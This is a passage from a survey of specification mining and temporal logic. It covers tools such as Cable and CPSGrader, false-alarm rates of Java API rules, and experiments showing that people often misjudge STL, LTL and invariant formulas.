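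*Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues, 2003) presents Cable, a tool that lets the expert judge scenarios in groups. Cable uses concept analysis, which sorts objects by the attributes they share. The objects are traces, and the attributes are the arrows of an automaton that each trace uses. The result is a hierarchy in which large groups contain smaller groups whose traces have more arrows in common.

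The thesis illustrates this with a faulty rule about files in the C language. A program that opens an ordinary file with fopen should close it with fclose. A program can also open a channel to another program with popen, which it should close with pclose. The faulty rule requires fclose in both cases. Checking programs against it produces a long list of violations that mixes correct uses of popen and pclose with real mistakes.

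In Cable, the expert might start with the group of all traces that call popen. This group contains both correct and incorrect traces, so the expert opens the smaller group of traces that call both popen and pclose. These are all correct, and the expert labels them "good" with one click. The remaining traces in the larger group never call pclose, so the expert labels them "bad". The repaired rule should accept the good traces and reject the bad ones.

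Ammons mined 17 rules from 90 traces of 72 X11 programs and corrected them with Cable. The corrected rules exposed 61 bugs, including serious race conditions, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. On average, correcting a rule with Cable took less than a third as many decisions as checking each distinct trace. For one rule about freeing memory, the expert made 28 decisions instead of 224.

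Fewer decisions didn't always save time. A second expert, who moved through the groups differently, timed the work on 11 of the rules. Cable was faster for four and slower for seven. On the memory rule, this expert made 42 decisions instead of 224 but finished only about 1% sooner. Ammons explains that the diagram summarising a large group can be harder to understand than the separate traces.

Cable can also fail if its automaton doesn't record the relevant difference. If calling a function twice is correct but calling it three times is wrong, an automaton with a single loop puts both traces in the same group, and the expert can't label them separately without changing the automaton. A person always assigns the labels "good" and "bad", and the method assumes that this person reads the diagrams correctly. That assumption needs to be tested in experiments on human reviewers.

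### Trusting some code more than other code

Le Goues and Weimer (2009), in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, question whether all traces should count equally. They compare mining specifications to learning English grammar from high school essays, and recommend relying on essays by students who passed.

Their rules all have the form "after a, the program must do b", such as locking and unlocking a file. They took the traces from source code by listing up to 20 possible paths through each method, a method being a named block of code. Then they measured signs of quality, including

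- how often a typical run would use the path
- how recently and how often programmers had changed the code
- whether someone had copied it from elsewhere
- how readable it was
- how much of the project its last author had written.

If the same ten lines are copied into ten places, the copies reflect one programmer's decision, not ten independent ones.

They weighted these signs by fitting a linear model to rules that people had already judged valid or invalid. The most informative sign was how often a run would use the path, followed by copying. They were surprised that the author's share of the project had no detectable effect.

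The first test of the idea used an existing miner. It found 75 valid rules from all the traces and the same number from the most trusted 60%, but only 56 from a random 60%. It found two from the least trusted quarter. Filtering barely changed the proportion of false rules, however. With only the most trusted quarter of the traces, 89% of the reported rules were false, compared with 90% without filtering.

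Building the signs into a new miner worked much better. They ran it on seven Java programs with a total of 866,000 lines, once with settings that balanced finding many rules against avoiding false ones, and once with settings that only avoided false ones. For comparison, they list results from an older miner by Engler and colleagues, which looks for pairs of calls that usually occur together, and one by Weimer and Necula, which pays special attention to error handling:

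| Miner | Valid rules | False rules | Share false | Methods that break a valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engler and colleagues | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| Weimer and Necula | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Le Goues and Weimer, balanced | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Le Goues and Weimer, cautious | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The large improvement supports the idea that careful code is better evidence of intent than careless code. But the 5% is only one false rule out of 21, so a second would have nearly doubled it. The cautious setting also misses more than half of the valid rules that the balanced one found. Le Goues and Weimer decided themselves which rules were valid, and they count every method that breaks a valid rule as a bug without asking the programmers.

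### Learning from noisy labels

Some newer miners tolerate errors in the labels instead of judging the code. Neider and Roy describe several that learn from positive and negative examples in linear temporal logic. They look for a short formula that minimises the share of examples it gets wrong:

(positive examples it rejects + negative examples it accepts) / all examples.

One method, by Gaglione and colleagues, uses a solver that distinguishes mandatory from optional constraints. The answer must be a well-formed formula, but agreement with each example is optional, so the solver looks for a formula that agrees with as many examples as possible.

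Suppose two formulas of the same length differ only on runs with a certain mistake, which one forbids and the other permits. The solver picks the formula that agrees with most of the labels on those runs, because it misclassifies fewer of them. This can filter out a careless labeller's errors, but if most labellers share a misunderstanding, the chosen formula will reflect it.

This works only with both kinds of label, because the formula "true" makes no errors on positive examples alone.

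### Java rules on 200 open-source projects

Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues tested existing rules on a much larger scale in *How Good are the Specs?* (2016) and let the programmers decide what was a bug. The extended version, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, 2019), adds a second experiment.

Legunsen and colleagues used two sets of rules for the standard Java library. Other researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand, formalising sentences in the library's documentation that contained phrases like "must", "should" and "it is better to". The other 17 came from 223 rules that Pradel and colleagues had mined from traces. Legunsen and colleagues had discarded the remaining 206 because they were too large to understand, covered parts of the library that few of the projects used, or imposed a pointless order on unrelated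 calls. The 17 were therefore the more promising of the mined rules.

A monitoring tool, JavaMOP, checked these rules while the tests of 200 open-source projects ran. The researchers then examined 652 violations of the hand-written rules, skipping 21 rules that were broken or unsuited to finding bugs, and a random sample of 200 out of 1,141 violations of the mined rules:

| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
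|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False alarm rate | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that found a bug | 11 | 3 |

The rates leave out the violations that were too hard to classify. Only 97 of the 114 bugs in the table are distinct, because several projects shared the same faulty library code. Programmers had already fixed two of the 97, and Legunsen and colleagues reported the other 95 with proposed repairs. By the time of publication, the projects had accepted 76 and rejected 3, and 16 were waiting for an answer. Inspecting the violations and preparing the reports took about 1,200 hours.

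The mined rules found four bugs, but hand-written rules had already found three of them. The project had not yet responded to the fourth, in which a program removes the first item of a list without checking that there is one. So the projects would have accepted all 76 repairs without any mining.

Earlier evaluations had reported lower false alarm rates. Legunsen and colleagues surveyed 17 papers on mining rules for Java. Seven reported a false alarm rate, from 0% to 73.9%, and only two of the papers had confirmed bugs with the programmers. One of the seven rates, Le Goues and Weimer's 5%, is the share of reported rules that were false. It isn't comparable with Legunsen and colleagues' 97.89%, which is the share of violations that were false alarms, because a single bad rule can cause hundreds of violations.

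### Why most of the alarms were false

One of the hand-written rules requires a program to check that a collection has another item before requesting it from an iterator, an object that goes through the collection one item at a time. This rule is a standard example in papers on mining and monitoring. In the experiment, 150 of its 154 classifiable violations were false alarms. Many programs had ensured in another way that an item existed, such as by checking the list's size or having just added something to it.

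The mined version of the same rule did about as badly, at 98.06%. It also forbade the harmless practice of checking twice in a row for a next item. If a program rarely does something, a miner cannot determine whether doing it would be wrong.

A rule can be right about most code and still raise mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that a function is used in 10,000 places, 20 of them faulty. If a rule flags all 20 faulty uses and 1% of the correct ones, which is about 100, then 83% of its alarms are false. If the rule instead describes a habit that 10% of the correct uses don't follow, it flags about 1,000 of them, and 98% of its alarms are false. A pattern that holds 90% of the time can therefore be a good description of a program and a very poor test for bugs.

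The hand-written rules also show that starting from the designers' own words isn't enough. Each rule was graded by how strongly the documentation was worded. In the main experiment, the rules graded "error" had a false alarm rate of about 91%, compared with about 77% for those graded "warning".

### When programmers disagree about a bug

Accepting a repair doesn't always mean agreeing that there was a bug. The maintainers of Joda-Time, a widely used date library, accepted all 40 repairs they received, 33 of them in test code. They commented on one that they weren't convinced it was necessary but that it would "cause no harm". By contrast, the maintainer of XStream, a library for storing data, rejected a repair that would have made some code safe for simultaneous use, when the documentation already told users not to use that code simultaneously.

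In the second experiment, Legunsen and colleagues monitored 161 hand-written rules on 18 larger and better-maintained projects and inspected all 742 violations. By the article's counts, about 87% of the violations they could classify were false alarms (the article also gives rates of 84.12% and 85.95%). They had reported 75 bugs when the article was written, with 13 accepted, 16 rejected and the rest undecided.

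Fifteen of the rejections came from one project, the image library ImgLib2, and all fifteen concerned the iterator rule. At least two of its developers thought the changes were a good idea in principle but rejected them because the extra checks would have cluttered the tests. One of them preferred to test iteration once, in its own place. Legunsen and colleagues still consider these cases bugs. Both sides understood the code, so more traces would not have resolved the disagreement.

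### Rules proposed by language models

Language models seem to propose better candidates than older miners. In the 2026 test described earlier, far fewer of Oca's properties than Daikon's failed to hold in general.

That is progress on one part of the problem, but it is a different measure from the false alarm rate in the Java experiment. A property that holds everywhere in a program raises no alarms until somebody changes the code. An alarm may then point to a bug or to a change the programmer intended, and the test of Oca doesn't show how often each happens.

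Language models could probably also sort alarms after they are raised. A large share of the iterator alarms came from code that had already checked the size of a list, and current models understand code well enough to recognise this. The ImgLib2 cases would be harder, because the answer depended on how much clutter the developers would tolerate in their tests.

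## Experiments on whether people can judge a temporal logic formula

In the cases so far, the traces left out part of what the designers wanted, and a person had to supply it. Usually, an engineer is expected to read the mined formula and accept or reject it. Papers on mining often treat this step as easy because a person can read a formula, unlike a neural network. Several research groups have tested how well people judge these formulas, and most participants made many mistakes.

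### The promise of interpretable formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first checked how researchers support the claim that temporal logic formulas are interpretable. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of these cited social science research to support their approach, but none of the three built that research into its method. None of the 25 had asked anyone besides its own authors to interpret a formula.

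Siu and colleagues suspect that "interpretable" usually means that the numbers in a formula stand for something and that the formula is fairly short. They quote one that Aasi and colleagues learned from data. In words, it requires one of two things:

- z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, and the speed v stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490, or
- z does not stay below 1.69, and y is below 10.54 at some moment between times 473 and 491.

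Anyone can read this formula, but a reviewer also has to work out which behaviours it permits and whether they are all acceptable, which is much harder.

The claim is still common. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns STL formulas from measurements of wireless networks and calls them specifications that "network operators can validate, understand, and act upon". In its conclusions, the paper supports this by citing the formulas' accuracy and low complexity, and suggests that language models could later explain the formulas to operators.

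### Does this formula guarantee a win?

To test the claim, Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge STL formulas for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red robots. Some maps have no red robots, and on the others they stand still. Each item showed a starting map and a formula that the blue team's plan would satisfy. The participant chose one of three answers:

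- The formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The formula is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The formula is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

In a made-up example, a red robot stands halfway along the straight path to the flag. The formula requires the blue robot to be at the flag at some moment in the first 20 steps and at home at some moment in the next 20. The formula permits a route around the red robot, which wins and is easy to picture, but it also permits the straight route, which loses, so the third answer is correct. To rule out the losing route, the formula would need a condition that keeps the blue robot away from the red one.

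Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public. To recruit experts, the researchers also emailed research groups in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Thirteen of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods. Everyone received an explanation of the game and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. Each person then judged 30 items drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

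The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average participant.

Participants leaned towards accepting formulas. They accepted far more often than they rejected, both when the formula was valid and when it permitted a loss and should have been rejected. Siu and colleagues connect this to a known bias that makes positive information easier to process than negative information. They also suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Either explanation makes the good results on valid formulas weak evidence of understanding, since a person who accepts everything gets all of those right.

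This bias is a particular problem for mining. Mined formulas can include faults, so the reviewer's most important job is to notice when a formula permits something bad, and the participants did worst at this.

The researchers presented the formulas as raw STL, as English text with each condition on its own line, and as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so the notation was probably not the main obstacle. Complexity had no significant effect either, although the formulas covered only a modest range, from 17 to 49 symbols. Errors tended to increase slightly with length and nesting depth.

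Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect). The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. If this holds for experts in general, a manager can't decide which reviews to double-check by asking the reviewers how sure they are. With only 13 familiar participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in their confidence.

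### Drawing example routes first

Participants might do better if they had to work through the formula before answering. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL* with 55 adults and a simpler game, in which one blue robot has 30 steps to reach a goal and must never come within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten formulas, each shown with a map, as either valid or invalid.

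Four of the 55 did the task while thinking aloud, and the researchers left their scores out of the comparison. The other 51 worked under one of three conditions:

- The control group read each formula and answered.
- The second group had to draw routes before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three routes that satisfied the formula and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied the formula and lost.
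- The third group did the same, and the software rejected any route that violated the formula. After three failed attempts in a row, they could give up and guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had plainly given up, for example by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. The accuracy and times below leave them out:

| Condition | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Average time |
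|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% (13 points) | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 18 | 3 | 66% (16 points) | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% (16 points) | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five or even ten points. It also lasted only one session, while much of the research showing strong benefits from this kind of exercise follows students for a semester or more.

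Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, since none of the three groups was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. Participants with more background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were more confident, and this correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

Hurley and colleagues found that whether a formula was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so the bias towards accepting formulas did not clearly reappear. This is some evidence that the bias is not general. But they analysed only a little over 400 answers, compared with 1,860 for Siu and colleagues, so they may have missed a smaller bias.

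The routes that people drew help explain their mistakes. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes violated the formula they were meant to satisfy. In some of these, people had ignored a whole condition, and in others they had missed a time limit by one step. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 routes.

Routes that satisfied the formula tended to accompany right answers when the formula was valid and wrong answers when it was invalid. The task explains the second result. A person who wrongly answered "valid" needed three winning routes that satisfied the formula, and many invalid formulas probably allow plenty of those. To support an "invalid" answer properly, the person had to find a losing route that still met every condition. A participant could therefore understand the formula well enough to draw three correct routes and still reach the wrong conclusion.

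One participant had a better strategy, a kind of falsification by hand. They imagined that the robot wanted to be caught. If the formula made that impossible, they only had to check whether the robot would reach the goal in time. Practice at breaking rules may be the most useful training for reviewers, and both research groups suggest something similar. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants would do better than formal methods experts.

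### Why 45% and 65% can't be compared directly

Accuracy was 20 points higher in the second experiment, but drawing routes may not be the reason, because the control group drew none and still scored 62%.

The number of answer options explains much of the gap between the two experiments. Suppose people know the answer to 20% of the items and guess at random on the rest. They would score 20 + 80/3, or about 47%, with three options and 20 + 80/2, or 60%, with two. Both scores are close to the experimental results. The first group scored 12 points above chance and the second scored 15 points above.

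Real participants don't guess evenly, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The experiments also differed in other ways:

- In the first experiment, a person who saw that a formula was invalid but picked the wrong reason got no credit.
- The second experiment's score leaves out the eight people who gave up.
- The formulas in the second experiment were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, which should have made them harder. But they used words such as "always" and "eventually" for the operators, while a third of the formats in the first experiment used raw symbols.
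- The games had different rules. In the first, the blue team also had to bring the flag home.

Neither score would be good enough for approving requirements by hand. At 65%, a reviewer working alone would misjudge about one formula in three.

### Misreading single operators

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL), the simpler relative of STL, that start with individual words. Two of them had attended a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed it.

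The study consisted of four rounds of surveys over two years. The first collected questions and likely mistakes from 90 students. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants had to decide whether a trace satisfied a formula, explain formulas in English, and write formulas for English sentences.

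In a follow-up, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested more groups, including people at a research symposium on a version of LTL for traces that end. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
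| Follow-up: 24 people from the symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| Follow-up: 31 beginners who had only a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up: 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little, but every group did worse at writing than at explaining. One class in the follow-up, from a course on temporal logic and autonomous agents, answered 92% of the earlier LTL test correctly, so people can learn to do this well.

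This is mildly encouraging for mining, because a reviewer mostly has to read formulas. But someone also has to write the templates, and mistakes there are hard to notice later. The most common writing mistake in the 2022 study was leaving out an "always", which makes a rule meant for every moment apply only to the first. The template in the TeLEx paper's steering example is also missing an "always" around it.

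People also repeatedly misread "until". Slides by Greenman and colleagues use the formula "red until blue, and always red", which means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Some people think "until" allows blue never to come on, so they take the formula to mean only that red is always on. About half of the group of 57 students made this mistake, as did two of the researchers. Other people think red must go off when blue comes on, and conclude that nothing can satisfy the formula.

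Another question asked for a formula that says red is on in exactly one state. A common answer was "eventually, red is on and then never on again". This formula requires red to be on for a last time but allows it to be on any number of times before that. Twelve of the 57 students made this kind of mistake, as did two formal methods researchers.

People also have trouble with finite traces, which matters because every recorded trace is finite. For example, an infinite trace in which red blinks forever can satisfy the rule "whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after that". But no finite trace in which red ever comes on can satisfy it, because each red state requires another two steps later. Seven answers in the follow-up missed this and described the rule as if it could hold.

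These tests used tiny examples, and Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no concrete use for the formulas and no tool for checking them. But mined formulas are often more complicated than the ones tested. The group has since used the mistakes it found as teaching material, presented in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026).

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 answers about whether a trace satisfies a formula. People did better on these questions than on capture the flag, which makes sense because they had to check only one trace. But they again had more trouble when the correct answer was no. In one round, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones for traces that violated the formula.

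### Program invariants: errors in both directions

A reviewer can also reject a formula that is correct. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) measured both kinds of error with 30 students at two South Korean universities. The students judged program invariants, properties that should hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. The invariants came from Daikon, the tool that CPSDebug uses to mine properties of passing runs.

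Each student received one of three small Java classes, which implemented a stack, a matrix and a polynomial. The students first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the code. They then judged between 84 and 127 invariants that Daikon had produced from 1,000 random tests. Between 65% and 83% of these were correct. The researchers identified the incorrect ones by running far more random tests and then examining by hand the invariants that no test had violated.

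The students misjudged an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. They did significantly better on the correct ones at both universities. The researchers had expected students to miss incorrect invariants, but were surprised that students rejected so many correct ones.

With error rates like these, having a person review every mined property helps, but much less than one might expect. Suppose that a tool produces 100 properties, of which 80 are correct, and that a reviewer misjudges 20% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. Both rates are near the middle of the ranges above. The reviewer keeps 64 correct properties and 8 incorrect ones. This lowers the share of incorrect properties from 20% to 11%, but the reviewer also discards 16 correct ones.

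Staats and colleagues found no strong cause for the errors. Program size, invariant length, and the students' grades and experience did not predict them. Some invariants were consistently harder than others, though, and the students who got the harder ones right were usually the better students.

The stack class contains a good example of an invariant that is hard to judge. One method returns the top item, or the special value "null" if the stack is empty. Daikon reported that the result is null exactly when the stack is empty. The invariant is false, because a program can put a null on the stack and read it back, but it sounds right and held in every test. Staats and colleagues explain that in such cases the tool's conclusion matches what the reader expects, and only a rare case contradicts both.

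The students who accepted this invariant may have understood what the designer intended. Whoever wrote the method used null to signal an empty stack, and probably didn't expect anyone to store a null. If so, the invariant roughly describes what the author wanted, even though the program can violate it. Staats and colleagues wanted to avoid questions about what the program should do, so they told the students to assume that it was correct and to compare the invariants with its current behaviour. The experiment therefore counted this invariant as incorrect. The students' error rates measure how well people judge whether a property holds for every behaviour of a system, not whether its designers want it to hold.

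### How far the results apply to engineers

These experiments included few experts. Only 13 people in the first capture-the-flag study were familiar with formal methods, and only seven in the second rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale. Real reviewers would presumably know more. Siu and colleagues cite older experiments by Vinter and colleagues on Z, another specification language. In those experiments, years of experience best predicted how accurately people read specifications, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Experienced engineers would therefore probably score above 45%, but researchers who took part in the LTL studies still made mistakes on formulas much simpler than many mined ones.

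The lack of tools is a stronger objection. In an earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst, which Staats and colleagues discuss, 33 participants used Daikon with a program that automatically checks code against its stated properties. With that help, they usually found it easy to remove incorrect invariants. An engineer with a simulator could also search for a bad run instead of imagining one. A program could probably check every possible route on a grid as small as those in the capture-the-flag games.

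However, these tools need something to check the formula against. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, no counterexample will appear. Such a shared error is much more likely with a mined formula than with one a person wrote independently.

The results are also harder to apply to engineering because everyone in the games knew exactly what the blue team wanted, and the difficulty was to work out what the formula permitted. Hurley and colleagues chose winning as a simple, checkable stand-in for what a user wants, and they argue that people would do even worse with vaguer goals. They may be right about complicated formulas, but anyone can see what a mined limit such as "the temperature is always at most 97 degrees" permits, and the hard part is to know whether 97 degrees is safe. An engineer who knows the seals and the casing might judge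 that easily, but without that knowledge even a logician could only guess. Scores at capture the flag are therefore weak evidence of how well people would judge such a limit.

Knowledge of the subject can also mislead readers. In Vinter's experiments, formulas that mentioned familiar things led readers to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the formula. A gearbox expert might accept a formula because it sounds like what a good gearbox would do, without noticing that, because an "always" is missing, the formula requires almost nothing.

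The diesel designers had both the relevant knowledge and a simpler task. They recognised the bug from a plotted trace of one run, which is much easier than judging every run that a formula allows.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, report encouraging results on a similar task. Users of their system search for video clips of a simulated car on a motorway by choosing conditions from drop-down menus, such as "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another car throughout". The system turns these conditions into a temporal logic formula and finds matching clips. Forty people without special training, recruited online, received about ten minutes of instruction, then matched such queries to clips and to English descriptions, with four options for each question. They did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

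In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI used the system to look for faults in a driving program and did better than with a fixed selection of clips. Amitai and colleagues avoided raw formulas because they thought learning the full logic would be too hard for these users. Before settling on menus, they let people in pilot studies type queries freely, but requests like "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too ambiguous for a formal system.

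These results fit the capture-the-flag experiments. People seem reasonably good at finding a clip that matches a formula, which requires one example, but poor at approving a formula, which requires that no bad example exists. It would therefore make sense for a program to search for suspicious runs and for a person to judge them. The person would still have to see the right runs, and a verdict on one run doesn't determine the limit for all the others.

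Some researchers have started to design methods that don't require people to read formulas unaided. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the person only labels traces and answers questions in plain language, but a study with human users is still future work. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) adds short explanations and timeline pictures to formulas, so that people who don't know the logic can compare them with the original requirement.

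Such aids need tests of accuracy, because people's opinions of a format can be misleading. For *SpecSyn* (2026), a tool that uses a language model to write program specifications, 17 graduate students rated how well specifications captured what each program was meant to do. They rated the tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. This is a good sign, but participants in the first capture-the-flag experiment preferred the English text, and it didn't make them more accurate.

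## A laboratory grader and other ways of adding intent to the data

People often make mistakes when approving a finished formula but are better at judging a single run, so an engineer can collect their judgments of runs before fitting the formula. Instructors at the University of California, Berkeley did this for a robotics laboratory, where they knew what they wanted from each exercise and had thousands of student programs to learn from.

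### A grader for student robots

In the exercise, students program a small wheeled robot to drive straight on level ground, go around obstacles and continue in its original direction, and head uphill on a slope. *CPSGrader* (Juniwal, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) presents a program that grades the solutions in a simulator. It first checks whether the robot does the task in a representative set of environments. If the robot fails, the program looks for symptoms of particular mistakes and gives the student hints.

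Each test for a mistake combines a simulated environment with an STL formula that describes the fault, so a robot that satisfies the formula fails the test. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives one of these formulas, which catches robots that get stuck against something:

eventually[0,60] always[0,5] (right bumper on or left bumper on)

A robot triggers this test if it keeps at least one bumper pressed for 5 seconds, starting within the first 60 seconds.

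Somebody has to choose the 5. Seshia's article *Explorations in Cyber-Physical Systems Education* calls writing such formulas tedious and error-prone, even for instructors who know formal methods well. Students also use different wheel speeds and strategies, which the numbers have to allow for. In slides for a talk, Seshia (2014), in *Formal Methods for Lab-Based MOOCs*, points out that instructors can more easily supply sample solutions with and without the fault. They therefore write the template and label the samples, and the program finds numbers that separate the two groups. (Seshia's article calls the faulty solutions "positive examples", the reverse of Neider and Roy's usage.)

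### How labels on both sides bracket a limit

Suppose an instructor has labelled six robots, and the template leaves the 5 seconds open as τ. The numbers here are invented:

| Robot | Longest time with a bumper pressed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 s | good |
| B | 0.9 s | good |
| C | 1.6 s | good |
| D | 8 s | faulty |
| E | 20 s | faulty |
| F | 45 s | faulty |

The formula has to hold for all the faulty robots, so τ can be at most 8. It has to fail for all the good ones, so τ must be more than 1.6. Any value in that range, including the 5 in the published test, agrees with every label.

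A tight miner given only the good robots would set the limit τ to 1.6 seconds and reject a robot that touched a wall for 2 seconds, although nobody had objected to that. Given only the faulty robots, it would set τ to 8 seconds and accept a robot that was stuck for 7 seconds. With both kinds of label, τ is still undecided between 1.6 and 8 seconds, and the program can show the instructor that range. But it still has to pick a number, and the labels give no reason to prefer 2 to 7.

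The width of the gap depends on how close the labelled cases are to the real limit. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, learn timing rules from good and bad traces. In one of their examples, a job finishes after 3.5 time units in the good trace and after 12.5 in the bad one. Any whole-number limit from 4 to 12 would separate them, so a job that took 8 units could be on time or late. In another example, the delays are 4.1 and 3.8, and 4 is the only whole number between them. The result is less precise than it looks, because the method considers only whole numbers unless the user rescales the clock. A limit of 3.9 would also separate the traces.

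With two parameters, the labels leave a region of possible values. A template for failing to get past an obstacle, which Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, take from CPSGrader, is always[0,τ] (y < y_min). It means that the robot hasn't reached the line y_min by time τ. Suppose a stuck robot never gets beyond 2 metres, and the slowest good robot advances 0.12 metres per second:

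- If τ is 20 seconds, the good robot covers 2.4 metres, so y_min has to be above 2 and at most 2.4.
- If τ is 40 seconds, it covers 4.8 metres, so y_min can be anything above 2 and up to 4.8.

The longer wait makes the test less sensitive to small differences in wheel speed. According to the grader's project page at UC Berkeley, each test stores ranges of parameter values, which the program derives from known correct and faulty solutions.

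### Does a passing robot work?

The Berkeley researchers tested the grader on real student work. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* lists nine tests from the published grader, each with 1,451 to 1,778 traces of student submissions, or about 15,000 in total.

In 2014 they also used the grader in a free online course. At its peak the course had 8,767 students, of whom 2,213 submitted at least one lab assignment and 342 passed. Around the sixth week, 86% of the students who answered a survey rated the grader as useful. Many students had dropped out by then, and they may have liked the grader less. (The project page reports that 86% found the grader's feedback "crucial", but Seshia's slides and article use "useful".)

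The results on real robots are more informative. Of the small fraction of students who bought the parts and built the robot, more than 90% reported that a solution that passed the grader also worked on the hardware with at most minor changes. The instructors had seen no such correlation among students on campus, who had been using the simulator without the grader. The hardware tests intent independently of the data, because whether the physical robot goes around the obstacle doesn't depend on the formulas or labels. However, the evidence comes from reports by a small, motivated group, and the two groups of students differed in other ways.

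In 2020, a Berkeley class of about 60 used a new version of the grader, then repeated the lab on a different kind of robot from the simulated one. This time, only a little over a third reported needing no changes or minor ones. The rest needed moderate changes, such as tuning parameters or adding delays. Passing the tests therefore seems to be good evidence that a program works on the kind of robot simulated, but weaker evidence that it works on another kind.

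Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reran two of the obstacle tests without labels. They fitted the template to each trace separately and grouped traces with similar parameter values. One group contained the traces from robots that never got past the obstacle, and the researchers concluded that this group would agree well with CPSGrader's own test.

Most of the traces also fell into a small range of parameter values. Students could submit as often as they liked, and a typical student would send in many wrong solutions before a few right ones. This clustering can inflate accuracy figures computed from the data. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 traces show robots that are obviously stuck or obviously fine, and 100 are close calls. A test that gets all the obvious ones right and guesses on the rest would score about 95%, but it would be useless for the close calls, where an instructor needs help.

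### What the grader takes on trust

CPSGrader depends on the templates, the labels and the list of faults, and the program can't fully check any of them.

The template for failing to turn back after an obstacle describes a robot that never reaches a certain area, beyond the obstacle and not too far to the side. It uses the robot's position instead of its direction, so a robot that drifted into the area while facing the wrong way would pass. Because more labels would only move the edges of the area, the instructor who writes the template has to notice the problem.

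Wrong labels are sometimes easy to detect. If the instructor in the invented example mistakenly labelled a robot with a 9-second stop as good, τ would have to be above 9 and at most 8, so the program would report a contradiction. But if the instructor mistakenly labelled a robot with a 4-second stop as good, the gap would shrink to between 4 and 8, and nobody would notice the mistake.

A program that can also choose the structure of the formula is less likely to report a contradiction. Ho and colleagues prove that their method finds a separating formula whenever a timed automaton, a state diagram with clocks, could separate the traces. Their method might therefore treat the 9-second robot as an exception by using a complicated formula. Learners usually look for a short formula to avoid such overfitting, so an unexpectedly long one may indicate a wrong label.

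Each test also covers only a fault that somebody thought of. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues grouped the traces for the turning-back test, they found three kinds of failure that the original grader hadn't separated. Some robots never passed the obstacle, and others passed it but failed in one of two ways to return to their original direction. Seshia's 2014 slides list learning about new "unknown" faults as future work. A robot with a fault nobody anticipated may still fail the general check of the task, but the student gets no useful hint. If the fault appears only in an environment that isn't in the test set, the robot passes.

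### Choosing which runs to label

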